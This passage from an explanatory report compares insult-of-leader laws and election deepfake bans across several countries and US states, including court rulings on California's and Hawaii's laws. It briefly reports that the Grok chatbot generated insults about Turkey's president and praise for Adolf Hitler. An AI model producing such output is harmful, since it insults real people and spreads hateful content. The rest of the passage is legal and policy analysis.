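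Two months later another Turkish court ordered a block on Grok's X account. Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns* reported that X had not carried out the order when the article was published. Even if X had blocked the account, users could still have reached the chatbot built into X, though not by mentioning it in a post. In July 2025 Poland also objected to Grok's insults to its politicians, including the prime minister, Donald Tusk, and its government decided to report xAI to the European Commission.

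### Arrests over AI pictures

Police in Indonesia and India have arrested people over AI images of their leaders, mostly under laws on forgery, false information and electronic data. In May 2025 Indonesian police arrested an art student for posting an AI-generated image of President Prabowo Subianto kissing his predecessor, Joko Widodo. The Jakarta Post (2025) reported that she faced charges of manipulating or altering electronic information. Police released her after she and her family apologised to both men, but did not immediately drop the case. A Jakarta Post editorial called the picture satire and warned that the arrest would deter others.

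In August 2026 police in the Indonesian city of Cimahi arrested a man over a manipulated video of President Prabowo. OECD's *AI-Generated Manipulated Video of President Prabowo Leads to Arrest in Cimahi* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the charges as identity theft and spreading misinformation. Delhi police applied forgery, defamation and criminal intimidation laws to a man accused of posting AI images of Prime Minister Narendra Modi and female leaders, according to OECD's *Man Arrested for Posting AI-Generated Defamatory Images of Indian PM* (2026). Both entries are machine-written summaries of news reports, so they are not reliable evidence of whether anyone could have mistaken the video or images for real. In July 2026 police in the Indian state of Odisha arrested a 19-year-old who ran an Instagram account called "funny_boy_manoranjan". IANS's *Odisha* (2026) reported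 that officers found his altered reels of the chief minister while patrolling social media.

Someone who draws a president kissing a rival can be guilty only of disrespect, but the police in these cases consider someone who generates the same scene with AI to have falsified data as well. Abolishing an insult offence would still leave AI users open to that second charge. Indonesia's Constitutional Court struck down the offences of insulting the government and state institutions in August 2026. Activists quoted by The Jakarta Post (2026) welcomed the ruling but said it would not be enough to stop the prosecution of critics.

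### Germany's section 188

Some democracies give politicians extra protection too. Section 188 of the German Criminal Code covers insult, defamation and slander against people in political life, down to local councillors. Parliament added simple insult to it in 2021, in a package of laws against hate crime that followed a far-right extremist's murder of Walter Lübcke, a regional politician. Insult under section 188 carries a maximum of three years in prison.

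The offence is narrower than its Thai and Turkish counterparts. The insult must be public, relate to the victim's role in public life, and be capable of making that person's public work substantially harder. German courts must also weigh the offence against the constitutional protection of opinion and art. Prosecutors can act without a complaint if they see a special public interest, although the politician may object.

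The dispute over section 188 grew in November 2024, when police searched the home of a Bavarian pensioner who had shared a mock shampoo advertisement calling the economy minister, Robert Habeck, a "Schwachkopf", or idiot. Critics saw a house search over a pun as proof that the section discourages ordinary mockery. They also argue that politicians, who have more ways to answer back than anyone else, should rely on the insult law that protects everyone. Supporters reply that organised abuse is driving volunteer mayors and councillors out of politics. The section covers both village mayors and federal ministers, but that argument fits the mayors much better.

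In April 2025 a court in Bamberg, Germany, gave David Bendels, the editor of a publication close to the far-right AfD party, a suspended sentence of seven months over an altered photograph. It showed the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, holding a sign that read "I hate freedom of opinion". The court treated the picture as a false factual claim that viewers might believe, which made it slander. Bendels said it was satire and appealed. The photograph was not edited with AI, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI-generated one.

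### What the Strasbourg court has held

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression and binds Turkey, France and Germany.

*Eon v. France* (2013) concerned a man who held up a small placard reading "Casse toi pov'con", roughly "get lost, you sad prick", as President Nicolas Sarkozy's car was about to pass. Sarkozy had famously said the same words to a farmer who refused to shake his hand. French courts convicted the man of insulting the president and imposed a suspended fine of €30. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the words were insulting, but found that the man was making a political criticism by satirically repeating the president's own words. It reasoned that punishing such conduct could deter satirical comment on public issues, and ruled against France even though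 the fine was small. The court did not decide whether a special offence of insulting the president was acceptable in principle, and France abolished its offence later that year.

In *Vedat Şorli v. Turkey* (2021) the court went further. Şorli had shared Facebook posts that included a cartoon of Barack Obama kissing Erdoğan, who was wearing a dress. He spent about two months in pretrial detention and received a suspended sentence of 11 months and 20 days. The judges found unanimously that Turkey had violated Article 10. They objected to the severity of a criminal sanction for such posts and to article 299 itself, because it gave the president more protection than other people. They held that a state's interest in protecting its head's reputation cannot justify that privilege, and that the appropriate remedy would be to bring article 299 into line with the Convention. Turkey has kept the article,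 and it jailed Göktaş in 2026, almost five years after the judgment.

### The case for insult laws

Defenders of these laws argue that an insult to a president also injures the state and the people who elected its head. Rudianto, who defended Indonesia's presidential insult articles before the Constitutional Court, argued that they separate criticism from attacks on dignity and honour. *Protection of the Dignity and Honor of the President* (Pujianti, 2026) reports that he also stressed that prosecution requires a complaint, which the older articles struck down in 2006 did not. The complaint rule stops zealous officials from prosecuting on a leader's behalf, but it doesn't help a satirist whom the leader wants to punish.

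The argument for protecting monarchs is different, because a king stands outside party politics and cannot easily sue or reply. Thailand's constitution places the king in a position of "revered worship", and Thai governments have told UN bodies that section 112 protects him as defamation law protects ordinary people. But the minimum prison sentence under section 112 is three years, longer than the two-year maximum for ordinary defamation. The European Court of Human Rights rejected a similar argument in *Otegi Mondragon v. Spain* (2011), holding that a king's neutral role as a symbol of unity does not shield him from criticism.

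Defenders' most practical argument for these laws is that they protect public order. A crowd may riot over an insult to a revered figure, and image generators let one person produce hundreds of degrading images in an afternoon. But to meet the standard in the UN Human Rights Committee's General comment No. 34, the state must show that this danger exists in the particular case. A minimum sentence that applies regardless of unrest cannot meet that standard.

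### The crowned baby in three courts

In Thailand, a caricature of the prime minister as a crowned baby is risky mainly because of the crown. Section 112, the royal insult law, does not protect prime ministers. But Thai courts have treated a crop top and Facebook posts that never mentioned the king as references to him, and a crown is a far stronger hint. If a judge decided the baby represented the king, the maker would face three to 15 years in prison. Otherwise, the prime minister could still turn to ordinary defamation law or section 16 of the Computer Crimes Act, which sets a penalty of up to three years in prison for posting a created or edited image likely to expose the person shown to contempt.

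The Turkish president has also headed the government since 2018, so the caricature clearly falls under article 299. In 2016 a court gave a man a suspended one-year sentence for sharing images that compared Erdoğan to Gollum from *The Lord of the Rings*. Nobody could have mistaken those images for photographs, so labelling a picture as AI-generated would not protect the person who shared it. A chatbot that posted the picture on X would probably face a blocking order.

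A German prosecution over the same picture would probably fail. The constitution protects caricature as art unless it attacks the core of a person's human dignity. The Federal Constitutional Court applied that limit in 1987 to drawings of the Bavarian premier Franz Josef Strauß as a copulating pig. A baby in a crown is mild by comparison and would hardly make governing harder. The maker could still have their home searched, as the pensioner in Bavaria did over something milder.

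## Bans on deceptive depictions around elections

Election laws on AI depictions protect voters from false information, usually only in a period around a vote, whereas insult laws protect a ruler's dignity at all times. Most of these election laws cover only realistic depictions, so they don't prohibit a crude cartoon that could bring a prison sentence in Thailand.

A legislature that bans deceptive depictions around elections has to decide whom the ban protects, how many days it lasts, whether prosecutors must prove an intent to deceive, whether satire or a label is a defence, and who can act before the polls close. Laws differ widely on these points. For example, a realistic, clearly labelled AI video of a candidate singing is legal in New York at any time, but posting it to win votes in South Korea is a crime for the 90 days before an election.

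### The argument from the final days

The lawmakers' best argument, which the Brazilian newspaper Correio Braziliense (2026) made in July 2026, is that a forged video released on the eve of an election can reach millions of people in minutes, while courts need longer to order its removal and candidates need longer to deny it. A candidate who loses because of a forgery can sue afterwards, but winning damages would not lead to a new election.

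The usual example is a fake recording that circulated two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023. In it, Michal Šimečka, the leader of a liberal party, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. Slovak law bans campaign coverage just before polling, which made the fake harder to rebut.

The argument that candidates lack time to answer a late fake supports a ban covering the last few days before a vote much better than one covering three months. A candidate has weeks to answer a fake that appears 80 days before the vote. Defenders of longer bans can reply that many voters who see a fake never see the correction, and that people who vote early by post cannot take their votes back. The argument also depends on officials identifying and removing a fake faster than the candidate can deny it, which is doubtful when the fake spreads through private messages.

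### South Korea's 90 days

South Korea's National Assembly passed its ban in December 2023, ahead of the April 2024 general election. Article 82-8 of the Public Official Election Act covers AI-made sounds, images and videos "that are difficult to distinguish from reality", as translated by Open Net Korea (2025), a digital rights group that has filed a constitutional complaint against the article. From 90 days before an election until election day, nobody may produce, edit, distribute, screen or post such material for campaigning. The maximum penalty is seven years in prison or a fine of 50 million won (about $34,000), according to The Asia Business Daily's *From Next Year's General Election, 'Ban on Deepfake Election Campaigns'*.

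The article applies no matter whom the depiction shows or whether that person consented. It therefore stops candidates from using realistic avatars of themselves, as Yoon Suk-yeol's campaign did with "AI Yoon" before he won the presidency in 2022. Legislators had disagreed sharply over how much to forbid. The Asia Business Daily's *'Deepfake Election Campaign' Ban Law Passes Subcommittee of Political Reform Special Committee* reported that they compromised on a complete ban during the window and compulsory labels at other times.

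The article does not exempt satire, so whether a satirist breaks the law depends on how officials interpret "difficult to distinguish from reality". The National Election Commission interprets it broadly. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*, it told internet companies in 2025 that a deepfake breaks the law if there is any possibility that voters will misunderstand it. It then filed its first complaint over a deepfake in May 2025. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*, the accused had posted images of presidential candidates in prison uniforms inside jail cells 35 times, along with ten news-style videos with AI-generated announcers.

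A ban on fake news bulletins is easy to defend, but a ban on fake pictures of politicians in prison is harder, because cartoonists have long drawn politicians behind bars to say that they belong there. A photorealistic image makes the same point but might also convince some people that the politician had been arrested.

South Korean officials have also removed political satire without using the election ban. In February 2024, about seven weeks before the general election, the Korea Communications Standards Commission ordered platforms to block a video in which President Yoon seemed to call his own government incompetent and corrupt. The maker had spliced it from a real speech, without AI, and the original title described it as an imaginary confession. The regulator relied on its general power over content that causes social disorder. The best argument for the order is that copies had circulated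 without the title, but the order also applied to people who had shared the video as satire.

Police have investigated a small but growing number of cases. 최 (2026), in *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*, reported that police investigated 26 people for illegal deepfake campaigning in the 2025 presidential election and sent three to prosecutors. For the local elections of June 2026, they investigated 87 and sent 26, about one in a hundred of the 8,192 people investigated for all election offences that year. Part of the rise is probably due to more policing, because police had sole charge of election crime for the first time and assigned 2,096 officers to it. The total number of suspects was double that of the previous local elections.

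The commission can also act without a criminal case. In December 2025 it reported fines of 5 million won each on two people in North Gyeongsang Province. MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025) described the fines as the first enforcement of the rules. They were probably for missing labels, because the 90-day window before the next vote had not yet opened.

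Officials admitted during the 2026 campaign that they could not keep up with material shared in closed online groups, according to *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026). The report also describes a dispute over a photo of a man resembling Cho Kuk, a candidate, seen from behind in a party jacket and carrying shopping bags through a market. The ban would cover such a picture if someone made it with AI to help a campaign, even though it could mislead voters only about whether the candidate had gone shopping.

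### Brazil's electoral court

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes the detailed rules for each election and judges disputes under them. The rules for the October 2026 elections come from amendments made in 2024 and 2026 to a standing resolution on campaigning.

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) added two main rules. Article 9-B requires campaigns to disclose AI-made content explicitly and prominently, with exceptions for improving picture quality, for logos and for the customary montage that puts a candidate and supporters in one photograph. Article 9-C forbids synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person in order to help or harm a candidacy. The ban applies even if the person has agreed, and at any time, because Article 3-C extends it to political content published before the campaign starts. A candidate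 who breaks it can lose their registration or, after winning, their office.

The court unanimously approved further rules in March 2026. TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) bans anyone from publishing, republishing or paying to promote new AI content that uses the image, voice or words of a candidate or public figure, from 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it ends. The ban covers still images as well as video, and labelling the content does not exempt it. Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the rule, said it was meant to prevent unwelcome surprises in the most critical period. This window fits the argument about the final days of a campaign far more closely than South Korea's does.

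In Brazil, platforms have to remove forbidden content at once, even without a court order, and share liability if they do not. The campaigning rules do not cover private messages that individuals send by consent, including messages in restricted groups. The 2026 text also bars AI providers from recommending candidates to users or producing sexual images of candidates, even on request.

The 2026 rules also let a judge shift the burden of proof to the person who published the content if it would be excessively hard for a complainant to show that it is synthetic. The publisher must then explain how and at what stages they used AI, and show that the information is true. This helps a candidate facing a convincing forgery, but it would also make it hard for a journalist to defend a genuine leaked recording, since the source may be the only person able to prove where it came from. A review from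 three Brazilian civil society groups, *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), describes the 2026 rules as a mixture of important advances and problems.

The TSE does not require a fake to be capable of misleading voters. In the 2024 race for mayor of Fortaleza, the candidate Evandro Leitão posted a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to declare their support. A regional court cancelled Leitão's fine of 15,000 reais, but the TSE restored it. In *Regimental Appeal in Electoral Special Appeal No. 0600201-63.2024.6.06.0118* (2026), the judges held that falsifying the content for electoral purposes was enough, regardless of any potential to mislead. Leitão won the race, and his penalty was a fine rather than the loss of office possible under Article 9-C.

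In September 2026 the court took up a test case over an AI version of former president Jair Bolsonaro's voice, which the Liberal Party had used in his son Flávio's campaign. Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026) reported that the decision could affect more than 50 election lawsuits, including cases over fake endorsements and invented opinion polls. Correio do Povo's *TSE julga hoje regras para deepfakes e IA em campanhas eleitorais* expected the court to keep the ban even for pieces that carried a notice. Maia (2026), in *Deepfakes impulsionam judicialização nas campanhas de Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro*, expected a ban on AI videos that confuse voters. That rule is narrower, because a voter who has read the notice is not confused. The text of Article 9-C fits the stricter rule better.

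Brazil's resolutions have no general exemption for satire. In one interim decision, the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) reasoned that realistic synthetic images of public figures without the compulsory label fall outside protected political criticism and become a matter of electoral transparency. A satirist who labels a still picture keeps that protection, but a label may not be enough for a video. The election law specialists Coura, Liz and Gomes argue in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the rules treat similar things inconsistently, because generative AI can now create from scratch what once required altering a real video.

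The electoral courts had received 9,571 cases about disinformation and irregular digital campaigning by 1 October 2026, up from about 3,400 by the same point in 2022, according to Spagnuolo's *Processos sobre desinformação e propaganda digital triplicam nas eleições de 2026* (2026). Their share of all election cases rose from 4.1% to 11.4%. Most concerned ordinary breaches of online campaign rules, so the total is a poor guide to deepfake litigation. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* reported a narrower count by a research centre and the legal database Jusbrasil, which found 403 decisions about deepfakes since 2020 and a 356% rise in 2026, but neither count separates forgeries from jokes.

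### Singapore's candidates

Singapore's parliament passed its law in October 2024, and it took effect in January 2025 (The Star, *Singapore enforces law to tackle fake online election ads*, 2025). Josephine Teo, the minister responsible, called it a carefully calibrated response (Chin, *Bill passed to counter digitally manipulated content, deepfakes during elections*, 2024).

The law protects candidates only from the day the government issues the writ that starts an election until polling closes. Because nominations close partway through this period, it also protects people who have paid their election deposit and agreed to have their names published. Mothership (2024) noted that the law does not cover content showing anyone else, so a deepfake of a minister who is not standing, or of a foreign president, is not an offence under it.

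Singapore's *Elections (Integrity of Online Advertising) (Amendment) Bill* (2024) makes it an offence to publish online election advertising that shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not, if the depiction is realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe it. A very small edit can be enough. One of the bill's examples is a video that adds a long pause between two sentences the candidate really spoke. Prosecutors do not have to prove an intent to deceive, but the accused has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the depiction was false.

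The bill exempts private messages and reports by authorised news agencies, but not satire. It does not mention labels, although a prominent one would make it harder to show that people would reasonably believe the video. A candidate can ask the Returning Officer, the official in charge of the election, to order a correction or removal. A candidate who knowingly lies in the request commits an offence. A social media company that ignores an order faces a fine of up to S$1 million. An individual who publishes the fake faces a fine of up to S$1,000, and a court can add up to 12 months in prison.

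### American states

Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California* counted 28 US states with laws on deepfakes in political communications by 12 September 2025. In June 2026, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *New York City Council candidate is accused of forgery over AI-generated posts*, put the figure at over half of the states. More than half of the 28 laws apply only within a certain number of days before an election, and most allow a deepfake that carries a disclosure. The laws usually cover media that is "materially deceptive", meaning that it would lead a reasonable person to believe something false about the person shown.

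Minnesota has one of the strictest laws. *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota* (Swaner, 2025) describes it as a criminal ban on knowingly spreading deceptive synthetic media to injure a candidate or influence an election. The ban first covered the 90 days before an election. The legislature later changed this to the 90 days before a party's nominating convention, plus the period from the start of absentee voting, which begins 46 days before an election. A first offence can bring 90 days in jail, and a repeat offence within five years can bring five years in prison. Officials and the people depicted can also ask a court for an order against someone they reasonably believe is about to break the law. Labelling the media as synthetic or intending it as satire is not a defence.

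Texas passed one of the first such laws in 2019. It covers only videos published within 30 days of an election. The offender must have both made the video and caused its publication, so someone who shares another person's fake commits no offence. Prosecutors must prove that the offender intended to deceive and to injure a candidate or influence the result. The maximum penalty is a year in jail. The law has no satire exemption, but openly satirical clips are hard to prosecute because of the requirement to prove intent to deceive.

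New York instead requires disclosure. Its 2024 law lets campaigns use deepfakes if they label the material as manipulated. It exempts satire and parody, and it lets candidates depicted without the label ask a court to stop distribution. The law isn't limited to a set period before an election, because a duty to disclose restricts speech less than a ban.

| | Who and when | What the authorities must show | Satire or label as a defence | Enforcement |
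|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Anyone depicted; 90 days | Realistic AI content used for campaigning | Neither; labels compulsory outside the window | Election commission and police; up to seven years |
| Brazil | Anyone, even fictitious, in audio or video; at all times. All new AI content on candidates and public figures from 72 hours before to 24 hours after the vote | Use to help or harm a candidacy; no proof of deception | No satire exemption; labels suffice only for still images outside the 72 hours | Electoral courts and platforms; fines, loss of candidacy or office |
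| Singapore | Candidates; writ to close of polls | Some of the public would reasonably believe it | Neither | Returning Officer's orders; up to 12 months |
| Minnesota | Anyone depicted; 90 days before a convention, or once absentee voting starts | Knowledge or recklessness, and intent to injure a candidate or influence the vote | Neither | Prosecutors and court orders; up to five years for repeat offenders |
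| Texas | Real people in video; 30 days | Intent to deceive, and to injure a candidate or influence the vote | Neither, but both are evidence against intent | Prosecutors; up to a year |
| New York | People depicted in campaign material; at all times | Knowing use without disclosure | Both | Candidates, through the courts |

US courts have found some state bans unconstitutional, including California's, which ran for 120 days before an election.

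### The New Hampshire robocall

The best-known American case began in New Hampshire, which had no election deepfake law at the time. On 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. It opened with "What a bunch of malarkey", a phrase associated with Biden, and told them to save their votes for November because voting on Tuesday would only help Republicans. Voting in a primary does not stop anyone from voting in the general election. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state Democratic Party.

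Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted he was behind the call. He had worked for Dean Phillips, a Democrat running against Biden, and Phillips's campaign denied any knowledge of the call. Paul Carpenter, a magician from New Orleans, said that Kramer had paid him $150 to make the recording and that it took less than 20 minutes. Kramer described the call as a warning about the dangers of AI. The day before the vote, the state attorney general's office told voters to disregard the message, so the correction came in time for some of them.

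The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, responded on 8 February 2024 by ruling that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under a 1991 law on automated calls, so callers need the recipient's prior consent to use them. The ruling covers every cloned voice in a robocall at any time, not only around elections, and doesn't require proof of deception. In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for a different offence, falsifying the caller ID with intent to cause harm. Lingo Telecom, which had carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million.

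At a trial in June 2025, a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer on all 22 counts of felony voter suppression and misdemeanour impersonation of a candidate. His lawyers had argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not sanctioned it, that the recording never gave Biden's name, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary. The jury gave no reasons, so it is unclear which argument persuaded it. Prosecutors lost under laws written for human callers, even though they had a recording of the call and Kramer admitted to it. The FCC's fine depended on a fake phone number, which a more careful caller would not have used.

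### Forgery in Queens

New York prosecutors have also used an older law, even though the state has a deepfake statute. In June 2026 police arrested Jonathan Rinaldi, who had run unsuccessfully for the New York City Council the year before. According to ABC News, he is charged with third-degree forgery and possession of forged instruments, which carry a maximum of two years in prison.

Prosecutors accuse Rinaldi of posting a false endorsement from the Queens Jewish Alliance, with its real logo, and a fabricated New York Post article in which a Democratic council member endorsed him. A picture accompanying the article showed the two men shaking hands, and prosecutors say Rinaldi made it by telling an AI platform to "face swap the man on the left". Other images showed his opponent in a shirt reading "Hot Girls for Zohran", a reference to Zohran Mamdani, the city's mayor. Rinaldi would neither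 confirm nor deny making the posts and called the case an attack on free speech.

Forgery in New York means falsely making or altering a "written instrument" with intent to defraud, deceive or injure. The law applies outside election windows and doesn't require proof of AI use. Unlike the disclosure law, it carries a prison sentence. It fits a fake newspaper article or endorsement sheet well, but fits a video of a leader with no writing in it poorly. The shirt picture falls somewhere between the two. The document requirement helps satirists, because a caricature imitates a face rather than a letter or certificate.

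### The test cases during a campaign

The caricature of the head of government as a crowned baby is legal under most of these laws. Nobody would take it for reality, so it falls outside the South Korean, Singaporean and American tests. In Brazil, however, the still image would need a label if it counted as campaigning, and a new one would be illegal in the final 72 hours even with a label. If the user animated the baby and gave it the leader's voice, Article 9-C could apply throughout the campaign, since the TSE does not consider whether the video could fool anyone. Brazilian rules also allow limits on an identifiable voter's online speech when it offends a candidate's honour or image, which raises some of the same problems as insult law.

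These laws were written for cases like the false confession video posted three weeks before the vote. It is illegal in South Korea, Brazil and Minnesota. In Texas it is illegal for the person who made and published it, but not for people who share it, and an audio-only version would be legal. In New York the leader could seek a court order because the video has no disclosure. Singapore's law might not cover it, because the law applies only once the writ is issued, and the 2025 election took place just 18 days later. Posting the video three weeks before that election would have been legal under this law, but republishing it after the writ would have been an offence.

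The false voting call is the most harmful of the three and fits these laws worst, because it neither praises nor attacks a candidate. In South Korea, prosecutors would have to show that giving a wrong date counts as campaigning. Singapore's law covers only online advertising, and Texas's covers only video. Minnesota's covers sound recordings shared with intent to influence the result, so it probably applies. Brazil bans campaigning by telemarketing and forbids seriously false claims about the voting process, but its courts would have to identify the caller first. In the United States, the FCC's ruling makes the call illegal without the recipients' consent, whatever it says about the election.

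## How US courts have judged election deepfake laws

Satirists and online platforms have challenged several state election deepfake laws in federal court, usually before the state had prosecuted anyone. Trial judges struck down laws in California and Hawaii, and in September 2026 another judge stopped Montana from enforcing its law against a political committee. Presidents of both parties appointed these judges. Minnesota's law survived an appeal in February 2026, but only because the politician who challenged it had waited too long to ask for an emergency order. The judges objected mainly to how broad the laws were, and none held that states must allow every deepfake.

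### How a court tests such a law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech, and it has no general exception for false speech. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, and the Court voted six to three to strike down the federal law that made his lie a crime. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for four justices, recognized only a few exceptions, such as fraud and defamation, which usually require proof of real harm. He also noted that the government could expose false claims with a public database of medal winners. Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result for narrower reasons, warned that prosecuting political lies carries a particular risk of censorship.

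Parody of public figures has stronger protection. *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988) concerned a mock advertisement in which the television preacher Jerry Falwell described a drunken sexual encounter with his mother. A jury found that nobody could reasonably take it for fact but awarded him damages for emotional distress. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the award, holding that a public figure who sues over such a publication must show a false statement of fact, made by someone who knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The ruling protects a caricature like the crowned baby. It gives less help to someone who posts a realistic clone of a leader's voice, because Falwell lost on the ground that no reader would have believed the advertisement.

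If a law reaches beyond the exceptions, the judge asks whether it depends on the subject or message of the speech. A ban on altered recordings of candidates is content-based because it does not cover altered recordings of, for example, film stars. It must therefore pass strict scrutiny, the hardest test in US constitutional law. The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and it is not enough to show that a ban is easier to run than the alternatives.

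Some limits on election speech survive strict scrutiny. In *Burson v. Freeman* (1992), the Supreme Court let Tennessee keep campaigners at least 100 feet from polling place entrances. The judges in the California and Hawaii cases accepted that a state has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but ruled against both states because their laws were not the least restrictive way to do so.

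### The Harris parody and California's ban

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, then the US vice president. In it, an AI-generated copy of her voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire" and said that anyone who criticised her was sexist and racist. Kohls labelled the video a parody. Elon Musk reposted it on X without saying it was a parody, and Governor Gavin Newsom of California responded that this kind of manipulation should be illegal.

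On 17 September 2024 Newsom signed AB 2839, which applied to people who share election deepfakes, and AB 2655, which applied to large platforms. Kohls sued within minutes of the signing, according to the *Kohls v. Bonta* case page of the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, the public interest law firm that represents him. The Babylon Bee, a satirical news site, and Kelly Chang Rickert, who also posts political humour, later joined the case.

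AB 2839 covered digitally made or altered audio and visual media that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. The material also had to be reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or to undermine confidence in the result through false depictions of election officials, ballots or voting machines. Anyone who received it could sue for damages and legal fees, and could sue people who had only reposted it. With a disclaimer, candidates could share deepfakes of themselves and satirists could share satirical ones.

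John Mendez, a federal trial judge in California, provisionally blocked the law in October 2024, two weeks after it took effect, and made the block permanent in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He found that the law discriminated by viewpoint as well as by subject, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate and ignored fakes that helped one. A fake clip of a governor pulling a child from a river would have been legal, but one of the governor pushing the child in could have led to a lawsuit. The law also set lighter rules for candidates and broadcasters than for speakers like Kohls.

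California argued that AB 2839 was close to the established exceptions for defamation and fraud. Mendez replied that defamation requires harm to a reputation, while AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm and also covered harm to electoral prospects, which is hard to measure. Fraud requires that someone relied on the falsehood and was injured, and AB 2839 required neither. His main objection was that AB 2839 let almost anyone sue and become what he called a "censorship czar", whereas defamation law lets the injured person sue.

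Mendez pointed to lawsuits under existing defamation, privacy and copyright law, along with fact-checking and public education, as less restrictive alternatives. He accepted evidence from the plaintiffs' expert that Community Notes, the system through which X users add corrections to posts, and the chatbot Grok were already working at scale. Grok is a poor example because only the month before the ruling it had generated insults about Turkey's president and praise for Adolf Hitler. Community Notes is a better example, though the state's expert argued that no correction can catch up with a convincing fake.

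Mendez also rejected the law's disclaimer requirement for satire. Satirists had to state that their work "has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody", in type so large that the notice would often fill the whole screen. Mendez wrote that such a notice "would kill the joke". California suggested that he strike the size rule and keep the rest. He refused, because satirists would then have to label their work while people who meant to deceive would not. That argument works only because he had already rejected the law's ban on deceptive fakes, which would otherwise have outlawed them altogether.

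Mendez also held that the law was unconstitutionally vague because people could not tell what it prohibited. For example, an invented clip of a candidate calling for open borders might please the candidate's base and alienate other voters, so nobody could say in advance whether it would harm the campaign. Even California's lawyer declined to say whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video, although the state had argued early in the case that a voter might have thought it was real.

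The order protects only Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert. California could still try to enforce AB 2839 against someone else, although that person would cite the judgment in their defense.

Mendez held that the law covered the plaintiffs' parodies because ordinary people had mistaken some of them for real. *Hustler* does not settle whether the satirical value of such a parody should count for more than its power to deceive. Mendez protected the parodies, which is consistent with how American courts have long treated political speech, but his ruling also means that a maker can deceive some viewers and still be legally protected.

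### AB 2655 and Section 230

AB 2655 failed for a different reason. It required platforms with at least a million Californian users to block or label deceptive election content and to give users a way to report it. Once a user reported material that broke the rules, the platform had 72 hours to remove it.

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. The section also bars lawsuits under state laws that conflict with it. Deciding whether to keep or remove a post is part of a publisher's job, so a state that penalises a platform for leaving up a user's deepfake is treating the platform as the publisher. According to Cahill (2026), the law firm that represents X, the court accepted this argument in August 2025 and permanently barred enforcement of AB 2655. Mendez did not need to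 rule on the free-speech claims.

Section 230 protects platforms, not the people who make or post a fake, so it would not have helped Kohls against AB 2839. Its protection does not depend on how harmful the content is, so a state could limit AB 2655 to the most damaging forgeries and still conflict with Section 230 by requiring platforms to act. Section 230 also bars conflicting state lawsuits as well as liability, so supporters of AB 2655 cannot easily rely on the fact that it let candidates and officials seek court orders but not damages. Congress could remove this obstacle by amending Section 230, but it cannot override the First Amendment by statute.

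### Hawaii's nine-month window

Hawaii's Act 191, passed in 2024, banned people from distributing materially deceptive advertisements with reckless disregard for the risk of harming a candidate or changing how people vote. The ban applied in every election year from the first working day of February until the general election in November. A first offence was a petty misdemeanour, and a violation intended to cause violence was a felony. Candidates, anyone depicted, and organisations representing voters likely to be deceived could also sue.

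The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien, a Hawaii resident, challenged the law before it could apply to them. O'Brien wanted to post AI images of Governor Josh Green holding signs that declared free speech cancelled and demanded labels on satire. She said she would not post them rather than add a disclaimer or risk prosecution. US courts treat such self-censorship as an injury in itself if the fear behind it is reasonable. The state argued that its law did not cover satire, but it never promised not to enforce the law against the plaintiffs. The judge took the lack of a promise as evidence of a real threat.

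On 30 January 2026, three days before the new window opened, Judge Shanlyn Park, a Biden appointee (The Washington Times, 2026), permanently barred Hawaii from enforcing Act 191 (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She followed much of Mendez's reasoning, including his remark about killing the joke.

The law's breadth counted heavily against it. At the hearing, the state's lawyer conceded that it applied to a private message seen by one person. It covered anything made with "digital technology", which it did not define, so a small edit to a photograph could qualify. Unlike California's law, it covered fakes that helped a candidate as well as those that harmed one, and Park did not find viewpoint discrimination in its text. She expected such discrimination in practice, though, because no candidate would sue over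 a fake that helped them.

Hawaii already had a law against knowingly publishing false information about the time, date, place or means of voting, or about a candidate's withdrawal. The state offered no evidence that this law and defamation law together were too weak to deal with deepfakes. Its lawyers had conceded that much of what Act 191 restricted would count as defamation. They meant to show that the act mostly covered unprotected speech, but the concession also made the act look unnecessary.

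### Montana's mailers

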